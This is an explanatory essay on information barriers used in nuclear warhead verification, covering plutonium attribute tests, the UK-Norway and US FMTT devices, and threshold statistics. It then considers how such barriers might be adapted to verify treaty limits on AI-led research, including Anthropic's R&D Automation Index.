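# Information barriers from nuclear warhead verification and the inspection of AI research

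## What an information barrier does and why AI research might need one

An information barrier is a measuring device, together with rules for its use, that takes in secret data and releases only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, usually "pass" or "fail". Weapons laboratories began developing such devices in the 1990s so that inspections could confirm that another party's nuclear warhead was real before its owner took it apart. Researchers who study how countries might police agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have since proposed similar arrangements for data centres and AI laboratories.

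### The inspector's dilemma

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads. One of them presents an inspector with a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead, but it could hold a dummy while the real weapon is still in a bunker. Opening the container would show the inspector whether the warhead is real, but also how the country builds its weapons. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what could leak, such as the ratio of a weapon's yield to its mass or the techniques that make a warhead small. A rival could use such facts to model the weapon, and another state or group could use them to build its own sooner.

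The law is also an obstacle to unrestricted inspection. In Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. In Article II, the remaining members promise not to acquire them. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British government's research, reports two readings of these articles. On the common reading, an inspector who learns something about a weapon's design may not pass it on. Britain and some other states hold that the inspection must not reveal design information to the inspector at all. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for an NPT review conference, states that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the treaty, which means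 that a host could not lawfully allow it even if it were willing.

In 1967, the United States tested how much inspectors miss when their access is limited, in an exercise called Field Test 34. As Anderson and colleagues recount it, inspection teams with different levels of access watched the destruction of 72 weapon shapes, 40 real and 32 fake. Teams with the least access judged fewer than half of the items correctly, while an inspector who called every item real would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Teams with the most access got about 80 per cent right. Teams did far worse when they measured the plutonium and uranium that came out of the process. The organisers tried to deceive them 80 times, and they caught at most three attempts. The final report concluded that high certainty required high access, and that this conflicted with secrecy.

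### From the detector to the light

Information barriers are an attempt to avoid that bargain. Norway and the United Kingdom, which began joint work on one in 2007, define an information barrier as "a system consisting of both technical and procedural elements". It keeps the owner's sensitive information from the inspectors while letting them confirm agreed properties of the item. The system checks measurement data against criteria fixed in advance and releases only an unclassified result.

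Plutonium is one example. The plutonium in a warhead is mostly the isotope plutonium-239, with a smaller share of plutonium-240. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector beside the closed container can record a spectrum, which is a count of the gamma rays at each energy. The spectrum is sensitive because anyone who had it could work out the exact isotopic mix. A processor inside the barrier therefore calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 and compares it with a limit the two sides have negotiated. In the Trilateral Initiative, a programme that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002, the limit was 0.1.

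If the true ratio is 0.06, for example, the processor switches on a green light because the ratio is below 0.1. Neither the spectrum nor the ratio leaves the box. The inspector learns only that the ratio is no higher than 0.1, since a ratio of 0.03 would have lit the same light.

Detecting weapons-grade plutonium in a container does not prove that the container holds a warhead, and the British programme that Anderson and colleagues reviewed aimed only to make it probable that the container held some kind of nuclear weapon. The inspection also depends heavily on the procedures around the instrument. The inspector may not see the contents or the full data, so the host puts the agreed instrument in place, and the two sides need rules to ensure that the instrument faces the right container and that nobody has altered either since the last check.

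### Hosts, inspectors and the things they check

The owner of the secret is the *host*, and the party that wants the claim confirmed is the *inspector*. Papers on AI verification call them the prover and the verifier. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the prover operates a computing cluster and the verifier audits it.

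Inspectors commonly put the question in one of two ways, by attribute or by template. An *attribute* is an agreed property tested against a threshold, such as whether the container holds more than a set number of kilograms of plutonium. A *template* is a stored measurement of a trusted reference item, which the inspector compares with later items of the same model. Someone checking gold coins could weigh each one against a legal minimum (by attribute) or compare it with a coin known to come from the mint (by template).

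Since the inspector never sees the raw data, both parties need to be able to trust the box. *Authentication* is how the inspector gains confidence that the device works as agreed and, for example, that nobody has wired the green light to come on whatever the container holds. *Certification* is how the host gains confidence that the device cannot leak information. A light flickering in a coded pattern, for instance, could transmit the whole spectrum. (British papers often use "authentication" to mean confirming the warhead itself.) Kowitt and colleagues remark that a barrier therefore moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier. They consider that problem extremely hard when the barrier contains modern chips, whose millions of components are too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

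### Sixty years of research and no treaty

*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) traces the intermittent research that followed Field Test 34. In 1989 American scientists aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* held a detector about 70 centimetres from a warhead for some 20 minutes and kept the entire gamma spectrum, with no barrier. A US Department of Energy study of 1996–97 concluded that it would be very difficult to establish that an item was a genuine warhead, and that inspectors might have to follow the item all the way from its military base. The Trilateral Initiative made a serious effort to develop a barrier. Its experts settled on three attributes for plutonium (that it is present, that its isotope ratio is within the limit, and that its mass exceeds a minimum) and demonstrated a prototype before the programme closed in 2002, after nearly 200 meetings.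 Britain had announced its own programme in 2000, which Norway joined in 2007. The British programme assumed that inspectors should learn nothing secret, and departed from both American studies on the ground that the technology had improved since. *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, a reading list from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, has some fifty papers dated 1998 to 2015. Work continues, and the barrier that Kowitt and colleagues built in 2026 uses about 500 ordinary analog parts, with no digital chip in the path of the signal.

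No arms control agreement, in force or expired, appears to have used an information barrier to confirm a warhead. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, reviews the main agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles but did not provide for monitoring warheads. START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited deployed warheads but counted them through the missiles and bombers that carried them. Perry's explanation is that no one could check individual warheads without exposing secrets, which has so far kept states from agreeing to wider limits.

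Inspectors carried radiation detectors under all three of these treaties, but the readings did not establish that any given warhead was genuine. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two looked identical from outside but had different warhead configurations, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Under New START, inspectors used the detectors to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018), and a host has little to hide in such an object.

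New START expired in February 2026, after Russia had suspended inspections during the war in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026). Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two governments were not discussing a replacement.

### An AI laboratory in place of the warhead

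Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* argues that nuclear rivals could agree on limits only once they had the technology to verify the number of warheads, and that AI needs an equivalent. It names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as one of the dangers on which rivals might then draw red lines. AI may need new verification technology, but the nuclear precedent is weaker than *We Need AI Treaties* suggests, because the treaties counted missiles and bombers.

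In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failure, and that states accepted considerable exposure to make them work. The two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, AI developers' secrecy concerns would shrink to a level that states have managed before. This is fairly persuasive evidence that governments will tolerate inspectors close to their secrets. It is much weaker evidence about information barriers, because none of those systems had to confirm what was inside a warhead.

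Verifying a rule on AI systems that develop AI would be more like verifying warheads than missiles. Satellites can see a data centre, as they can a missile silo, but they can't show whether it is answering customers' questions or running AI systems that design the next model. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that totals such as the computation spent on training, or the split between training a model and running it, reveal little about compliance with detailed rules, and that inspectors need evidence about individual pieces of work. That evidence is inside the laboratory, among its most valuable property. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), algorithms, and training and user data as highly sensitive, and notes that past verification schemes had to avoid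 leaks that threatened security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets.

So, as with warheads, the host has a secret worth stealing and reason to fear the inspector. In Cankaya's worst case, the inspector is a rival government working with all of its own companies to steal weights and code. The inspector's question can also be narrow, such as whether AI systems led more than an agreed share of the laboratory's research projects this quarter. Cankaya's design resembles the path from detector to green light in a warhead inspection. Devices on the network cables record what the computers send and receive. The inspector gets only a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record, later picks some records at random, and has the host feed them into a sealed facility that releases an answer in a pre-agreed form.

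AI research has no equivalent of Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a laboratory and its government could let a trusted auditor read everything under a confidentiality agreement. For a purely domestic rule, they might well prefer that. The British nuclear programme considered such "privileged inspectors" and rejected them as incompatible with national security. The case for a barrier in AI is therefore strongest where the inspector answers to a competitor or a foreign state.

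A more fundamental difference is what inspectors can measure. Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at fixed energies that the host cannot change. The host can still cheat by shielding the item or presenting the wrong one, but it has to do so with physical objects. Evidence about AI research consists of logs, code, messages and approvals. The laboratory's own staff and machines produce all of it, and they could alter it or fail to record it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* draws a similar but broader contrast between nuclear verification, which depends on physical measurements that trained experts can independently validate against objective standards, and AI, which has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur.

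The AI proposals partly close this gap. A fingerprint taken as the data cross the cable stops the host from changing the record afterwards. Rerunning a recorded computation then tests whether the declared model, given the declared input, produces the recorded output. This is probably AI's closest equivalent to measuring gamma rays from a warhead, because the laboratory cannot choose the result of the arithmetic. However, Cankaya and colleagues warn that exact reruns are difficult and do not include them in their own design. A rerun can also only confirm that a computation took place. It cannot check a log entry stating that a scientist thought of the experiment and the model merely carried it out, and a rule about AI-led research would depend on such entries.

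## Choosing a claim that can be answered yes or no

Before anyone builds an information barrier, the two sides have to agree on the question it will be used to answer. "Is this a warhead?" is a poor choice because no single measurement can answer it, and a complete answer would reveal the weapon's design. Weapons laboratories replaced it with several narrower questions about the plutonium inside. An inspector checking whether AI is running a laboratory's research would also need narrower questions, and these are harder to identify.

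### Six facts about plutonium

*Methods for Attribute Measurement and Alternatives to Multiplicity Counting* (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2000) lists six attributes of plutonium from a nuclear weapon. The United States was developing equipment to check them at a storage site at Mayak, in Russia. The right-hand column below gives examples of other material that would pass.

| Attribute | Requirement | What else would pass |
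|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Plutonium-239 detected with at least 99.9% confidence | Any plutonium, even a laboratory sample |
| Isotopes | Less than 10% plutonium-240 | Weapons-grade plutonium that never went into a weapon |
| Mass | Above a threshold | A fraction of one weapon's plutonium |
| Age | Separated before January 1997 | Old stock of any origin |
| Chemical form | Metal, not oxide | Ingots and scrap |
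| Shape | Symmetrical about an axis | A plain cylinder |

The age test works because plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium shows when a plant last purified the plutonium. The unclassified mass threshold for material from weapons was 500 grams, far below the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

A plain 600-gram cylinder of weapons-grade plutonium metal, purified in 1990, would pass all six tests, although it has never been in a weapon and has no explosive or detonator. The device would not have made a mistake, because all six statements are true of the cylinder, but together they do not show that an object is a warhead.

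Later designers chose a shorter list. In *Third-Generation Attribute Measurement System Conceptual Design Report*, Dale, DeSimone and colleagues (2009) planned a device at Los Alamos National Laboratory for sealed canisters of plutonium. It would check only mass, isotope ratio and age, so a can of plutonium oxide powder could pass. They wanted the device to do only what the job required, because a simpler device is easier for both parties to trust.

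How much these gaps matter depends on the agreement's aim. If the aim is to lock away weapons-grade plutonium, a host that hands over an ingot instead of a weapon part has still given up the plutonium. If the aim is to count dismantled warheads, the same substitution could let the host keep a weapon.

### What makes a claim usable

The plutonium list suggests five tests for any claim that a barrier is to answer.

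The claim has to fit the rule being checked, because the rule determines which result of a measurement counts as a pass. Dale and colleagues allowed for a pass on the age test to mean that the plutonium was older than the threshold or, possibly, younger. Old plutonium fits a rule about dismantling Cold War weapons, but if a rule required a host to hand over its newly produced plutonium, the same measurement would have to show that the plutonium was younger than the threshold.

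The property must also leave a measurable trace. Kouzes and Geelhood reported a problem with the "metal, not oxide" attribute. Designers had taken a gamma-ray peak at 871 kiloelectronvolts as a sign of oxygen, but new measurements showed that it indicated nitrogen. A device that relied on the peak could have worked perfectly without showing whether oxide was present.

Both sides need to agree on a threshold before the first measurement, and preferably on how much error to allow around it. The draft specification for Mayak called for a measured mass within 10 per cent of the true value nine times out of ten. Without such numbers, the two sides will be arguing about compliance again after the device gives its result.

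A pass should be hard to fake. Plutonium meets this requirement because the only practical way to imitate weapons-grade plutonium is to use some. The amount needed for each fake depends on the threshold. A host could cut four kilograms of plutonium into seven decoys that each pass a 500-gram threshold, but the same amount would make only one decoy if the threshold were four kilograms.

The last test is that the answer should reveal little, and the higher threshold would reveal more. An inspector who sees a green light at 500 grams learns almost nothing about the design, but a rival who sees one at four kilograms learns that this weapon needs at least that much. Repeated questions are also dangerous, because each yes or no carries up to one bit of information, enough to halve the range of possible values. If an inspector knows that the mass lies between zero and eight kilograms and may choose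 a new threshold each time, ten answers will locate it to within eight grams (8,000 divided by 2¹⁰). The parties therefore have to agree on one threshold and keep it.

### Four claims about AI research

Suppose a treaty limits how far AI may take over AI research. The table applies the five tests to four claims a laboratory might make under it.

| Claim | Bears on the rule? | Can be measured? | Agreed threshold? | Costly to fake? | Reveals little? |
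|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These chips ran only inference | Weakly; fits a ban on training better | Largely, from network traffic and reruns | Needs a definition of training | On these chips, yes; elsewhere, no | Yes |
| The model used for internal research is a registered one that passed agreed evaluations | Yes, if the evaluations test research ability | Identity, yes; use of other models, poorly | Exact match and a pass mark | No, if other machines are out of view | Yes |
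| AI-led work stayed below an agreed share of research | Directly, though share is not speed | Only by judging records | A percentage, but of no settled unit | No; relabelling is cheap | Yes, if the threshold stays fixed |
| A named person approved every training run before it began | Partly; shows accountability, not who did the work | Yes, from signed and timed approvals | Needs a minimum size of run | Backdating, yes; careless approval, no | Yes |

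**The inference claim** is the closest of the four to a physical measurement but the least useful for this treaty. Training changes the numbers inside a model, while inference runs the finished model to get answers. An AI agent that reads results, writes code and plans the next experiment is doing inference the whole time. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that, as of August 2026, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A data centre could host all of them, and its operator could truthfully report that it ran only inference.

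A laboratory could also easily exploit the line between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers and a separate step then adjusts the model according to how good they were. If the laboratory made the adjustments at another site, the inspected chips would have run only inference but still helped to train a model. The claim would suit a ban on large training runs, provided inspectors knew about all the other chips.

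A claim about a registered model is more promising, because it limits what the agents are as well as what the chips do. Outsiders may never have seen the model a laboratory uses for its own research. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic in late 2026, the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An inspector could check a model's identity by comparing it with a registered reference copy.

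Requiring an exact match would be awkward, though, because even a little further training changes a model's fingerprint. A laboratory that adjusted its research model every week would keep failing the check without having done anything wrong. The parties would need to agree on how much change requires a new evaluation. They would also need evaluations that test what the rule covers, since a model that passed a test on biological weapons might still be very good at AI research. A single device also couldn't confirm the claim about "the model used", because a researcher could consult a stronger model on a machine the device doesn't monitor.

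The approval claim is more modest than these, but it is well suited to a yes-or-no answer because a signature leaves a definite record. If the laboratory gives the inspector a fingerprint of each approval before the run starts, it cannot invent the approval afterwards. Because researchers start many tiny runs, the parties would have to set a minimum size for the runs the claim covers. They would also have to stop a laboratory from splitting a big run into pieces below that minimum.

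It is harder to verify that a signature reflects real review. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a Business Today article on a study by Anthropic, reports that the company's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people to give instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals. A laboratory with idle agents has a strong incentive to make approval quick. An inspector could confirm that the head of training signed at 9.02 and that the run began at 9.05, but not that she had read the plan. That may be enough for a rule that only requires someone to be answerable, but it would do little to keep people in control of research.

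### Anthropic's 26 per cent

The claim about AI-led work addresses the treaty's subject most directly, and one laboratory already publishes a number for it. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is an American database that breaks jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did the same for AI research, listed more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each:

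- 0, not used
- 1, marginal: AI is occasionally convenient but does not change how the work is done
- 2, assists: AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything
- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close human direction
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output
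- 5, autonomous: AI works end to end with little or no human involvement

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the tree's finest level. Claude investigated how the company carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels on the scale. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

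The rise shows a risk in negotiating a cap. A limit of 10 per cent would have looked generous in February, but the laboratory would have broken it within six months.

The index would be hard to use as evidence of compliance. Anthropic's models made the ratings, so the host's product both did much of the work and judged who had led it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Epoch AI, whose staff made their own ratings, described the exercise as "quite subjective".

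Even with an independent judge, the main difficulty would remain the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads". Since more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above and 26 per cent was at level 4, more than 64 per cent must have been at level 3, just below the line. If a slightly different reading of the scale moved a tenth of that work up a level, Claude's share would rise from 26 to over 32 per cent. Under a cap of 30 per cent, the laboratory would become non-compliant even though nobody had changed how they work.

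The share also depends on what one counts. If AI leads only one of four research tasks, "run the experiment", its share is 25 per cent. If that task is split into writing the code, launching the run, watching it, collecting the results and plotting them, AI leads five tasks out of eight, or 63 per cent. Counting code or hours gives other figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put Claude's share of the code that the company merged in May at over 80 per cent. According to Business Today's account of the staffing study, by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. That would give the agents about 86 per cent of the total hours, although the study covered lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers.

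It is hard to get a reliable answer by surveying staff. Anthropic surveyed its employees about automated research for a risk report in February 2026. In a review of that report, METR (2026) recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more granular response options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Share, speed and the research intern

Even a perfect measure of AI's share might miss the rule's purpose. Governments would presumably limit AI-led research for fear that AI progress would become too fast to control, but people working closely with AI can speed up that progress a great deal without letting the AI lead. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's risk report had overlooked large accelerations that could come before full automation.

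In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. The rate of progress is a more direct measure of the danger than a count of tasks, but an estimate with such a wide interval could not settle whether a laboratory had stayed below, say, twice the earlier rate.

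The same review shows that a threshold without a number is hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy refers to "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. He also defended heavy redactions to the report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The company was still willing to publish the 26 per cent figure, so a claim about AI's share does very well on the test of revealing little.

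Anthropic does not appear to have revised the index by early November. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the September figure on 17 October.

OpenAI describes its progress in terms that cannot be converted into a share. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of how far automation had gone inside a leading AI company.

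The intern is a milestone for what a system can do, whereas Anthropic's index measures how much of the work a system did. A laboratory could have such an intern and hardly use it, or use it for nearly everything. It is also unclear where the intern would fall on Epoch AI's scale. "Under human direction" sounds like level 3, but completing several days of work from a single request sounds like level 4. If one treaty covered both companies, they could sincerely describe the same agent differently.

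### Writing down what "led by AI" means

In a case that must be very common, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps failing. The agent proposes twelve fixes, the researcher strikes out two, the agent tests the other ten, and the researcher approves the best one. By Epoch AI's wording this is level 4, because the agent did most of the task and a person corrected its course and approved the output. It is also level 3, where the "human still makes calls", because the researcher decided which two fixes to strike out.

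The designers of a sealed device need a coding rule to resolve this, however accurate the device is. A coding rule is a written instruction for sorting cases that leaves as little as possible to the judgment of the person or model doing the sorting. For AI-led work, the rule would have to define a task, perhaps as everything between the opening and closing of one entry in the laboratory's project tracker. It would have to weight each task, for example by the computing time it used, so that a laboratory gains nothing by splitting tasks. It would also have to specify which act makes a task AI-led or human-led. One option is to count a task as AI-led if the agent wrote the plan and no person changed it before the results came in, which would make the twelve fixes human-led. The rule should also cover tasks with missing records, and probably count them as AI-led, because otherwise a laboratory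 could lower its AI-led share by losing files.

Both parties could try the rule on a set of old, harmless records before signing. If their raters disagreed about one task in ten, the measured share could be off by as much as ten percentage points, so a reading of 26 per cent would not show whether the true share was under a cap of 30 per cent. They could then tighten the wording or choose a cap further from the share they expect to measure.

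Faking would remain the weakest point, and it would be easier than with warheads, where a decoy uses up some of the host's plutonium. A host that wanted to stay under the cap could tell its staff to change one word in every plan, which takes seconds and leaves the agent in charge. The parties might require the researcher to write the plan before the agent sees the problem, but a laboratory could have someone copy out a plan that an agent had produced elsewhere, and nothing in the record would look wrong.

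## Measuring against a threshold behind a barrier

Physicists have measured plutonium isotopes through the walls of closed containers for decades. Norway and the United Kingdom developed a device that does this behind an information barrier to check the isotope ratio.

### From gamma rays to a green light

The device consists of a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit. Each gamma ray the detector absorbs produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy, and the unit sorts the pulses by size and counts them. The result is a spectrum with narrow peaks at the energies the material emits. Cheaper detectors would merge neighbouring peaks. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009), in *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, explained that a high-resolution detector was chosen because it gave high confidence in the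 result and made the device harder to fool.

A program then has to calculate a ratio from the peaks. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, shows peaks of both plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 in the region around 600 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The area of a peak gives the number of gamma rays from that isotope, but other gamma rays that lose part of their energy on the way are counted at the same energies. The program estimates this background from the spectrum on either side of the peak and subtracts it.

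Suppose, for illustration, that this leaves 10,000 counts in the plutonium-239 peak at 646 keV and 1,800 in the plutonium-240 peak at 642 keV. Gram for gram, plutonium-240 emits about three times as many gamma rays at 642 keV as plutonium-239 does at 646 keV. The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 by mass is therefore 3 × 10,000 / 1,800, or about 16.7.

The ratio is convenient because many quantities the inspector doesn't know cancel out. The two peaks are so close in energy that the container wall absorbs nearly the same fraction of the gamma rays in each. A thicker wall or a more distant detector lowers both counts but leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

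The last step is to check whether the sample's ratio is above the threshold, since Norway and the United Kingdom divide plutonium-239 by plutonium-240. The Trilateral Initiative divides plutonium-240 by plutonium-239, so its maximum of 0.1 is equivalent to a minimum of 10 here. A ratio of 16.7 passes, and the light turns green. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's account of their first prototypes, the unit deletes everything it has collected as soon as it shows the result, and a red light can mean either that the declared material is absent or that there is too little of it.

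Deleting the raw readings matters because they could reveal more than the isotopic mix. According to calculations by FFI (2012), the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, combining neutron and gamma-ray measurements would also reveal the mass of each isotope and, if the weapon's core is a hollow sphere, possibly its radius and thickness.

### Cobalt, then plutonium

The partners started with cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, instead of plutonium so they could work on the technical problems without handling anything sensitive. The British Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built another from the same design. In June 2009 both prototypes worked during a mock inspection in Norway, where a cobalt source stood in for the plutonium in a bomb.

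This was an easy test of the analysis. Cobalt-60 has two strong peaks far apart, and the program only had to report whether they were there, not separate two isotopes of the same element or calculate a ratio. The trial mainly showed that a jointly designed box could go through an inspection and produce an answer.

The harder test came in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority. As Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015, the team measured plutonium samples of some hundreds of grams each, with a range of isotope ratios. They then changed the device to make its results more accurate, and in 2014 they tried the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples. (They also wrote the software in two versions, to see which was easier to check.)

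The partners used these results to evaluate how often the device would give a false pass or a false alarm in a laboratory. Their 2015 paper doesn't give the rates. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to rely on the device, because a green light is much weaker evidence if the device is wrong one time in ten than if it is wrong one time in a thousand. The partners considered it more important to work out how to interpret the light when nobody knows the true ratio of the object in the container. At Dounreay, the samples came from a civil site and no host had a motive to cheat.

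Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) later ran the published algorithm on gamma-ray data collected during the project, in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*. They found a few discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks and concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined whether other radioactive sources could interfere with the result.

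Two years later, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) tested the algorithm on used reactor fuel, which contains many radioactive substances besides plutonium. The ratios agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an established program for measuring plutonium isotopes, although the other substances caused some discrepancies. Both sets of findings were preliminary, but together they suggest that the basic calculation is sound and becomes less reliable when radiation from other substances complicates the spectrum. A dishonest host could cause this on purpose by putting another source next to the plutonium.

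Aitkenhead, Owen and Chambers (2012), in *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium*, developed neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples) as an alternative to peak fitting for getting the ratio. A network may handle a messy spectrum better, but it is harder for two suspicious parties to follow than a formula with a subtraction and a division.

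In 2015 the device's makers stressed that it was a "research tool" for learning how two parties can build and keep confidence in equipment, and that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, described the whole area as scientifically unexplored, with few approaches tried and few laboratories equipped to test them.

### The American cabinet

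The United States had earlier designed a much heavier machine to show a Russian delegation in what became known as the Fissile Material Transparency Technology (FMTT) demonstration. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999) set out the plan, in which the machine was to check all six plutonium attributes in the Mayak list. The demonstration had to convince the visitors that the machine could measure secret weapon parts without revealing anything secret, and that an inspector could fully check how it worked.

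Two germanium detectors and a neutron counter with 36 gas-filled tubes surround a single measuring position. Their signals go into a shielded metal cabinet, where four small computers analyse them. A fifth computer compares the results with thresholds stored in read-only memory, which no one can rewrite during an inspection.

The answers leave through a *data barrier* made of simple circuits and optical fibres. Light travels only one way through the fibres, so nothing can pass from the display back into the cabinet. Each of the six answers is held in a circuit that can change state only once per measurement, so a rigged computer cannot send out the spectrum by flickering a light. The display has eight green and eight red lights. Six pairs show the attributes, and the remaining four lights show whether the cabinet is secure or open, whether the measurement has finished and whether something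 has broken.

A separate unit, the *security watchdog*, controls the power. It is made of relays and contains no chips or software. If anyone opens a door, the watchdog cuts the power to everything else, and the data disappear because the computers store nothing permanently. Power returns after about 20 seconds, but only if no secret item is present. The watchdog detects such an item with a mechanical switch. Every container presses the switch when it is put in place, except those modified to hold harmless material. With the doors open, inspectors can therefore watch the machine measure reference samples, but never a weapon part.

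The watchdog has no data connection to the computers, so a program inside them has no signal it could use to behave correctly with a reference sample and differently with a secret item.

*Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* describes the instrument as the second application of a design approach worked out with a joint group from the US energy and defence departments. The instrument can be used to answer more questions than the Norwegian-British box, but it also gives the parties more to examine, with five computers and three detectors. The Norwegian-British team, by contrast, started from the assumption that complex equipment would be hard to check, and that convincing politicians it had been checked would be even harder.

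Each added test also increases the chance of an error. If each of the six tests passes a genuine item 98 times in 100, and the errors are independent, about 11 per cent of genuine items will show at least one red light. MacArthur's design reduces this problem for one attribute by treating an item as oxide only if both the gamma-ray and the neutron measurements indicate it. But a host trying to hide oxide then has to defeat only one of the two measurements.

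### Where to put the pass mark

Even a well-built detector gives slightly different readings each time, because radioactive decay is random. A hypothetical device has a pass mark of 10, and its readings form a bell curve around the true ratio with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the readings therefore fall within 0.5 of the true ratio.

A genuine item with a ratio of 11 is two standard deviations above the threshold of 10, so it passes about 98 per cent of the time. An item with a ratio of 9.5 should fail, but it is only one standard deviation below the threshold, so it passes about 16 per cent of the time.

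The parties could leave the rule at 10 and set the device to turn green at some other reading:

| Light turns green above | Item at 11 fails (false alarm) | Item at 9.5 passes (false pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 10.5 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 11 | 50% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 10.5 makes the inspector about seven times less likely to accept the bad item. For a host with 100 genuine warheads, each with a ratio of 11, it also raises the expected number of red lights from about two to about 16. The host would have to explain each one without revealing the ratio, and its own government might wonder whether the inspector was looking for an excuse.

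Both parties gain if the readings scatter less. If the scatter comes only from counting, it shrinks with the square root of the number of counts, so measuring for four times as long halves it. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and the threshold back at 10, the genuine item almost never fails and the bad one passes only 2.3 per cent of the time.

Measuring for longer doesn't help if the program is biased. Suppose it fits the peaks badly and overestimates every ratio by 0.5. The item at 9.5 then gives readings centred on 10 and passes half the time, whether the measurement lasts ten minutes or a week. The problems with peak fitting and background that Reistad and colleagues found in 2019 are therefore more worrying than ordinary scatter.

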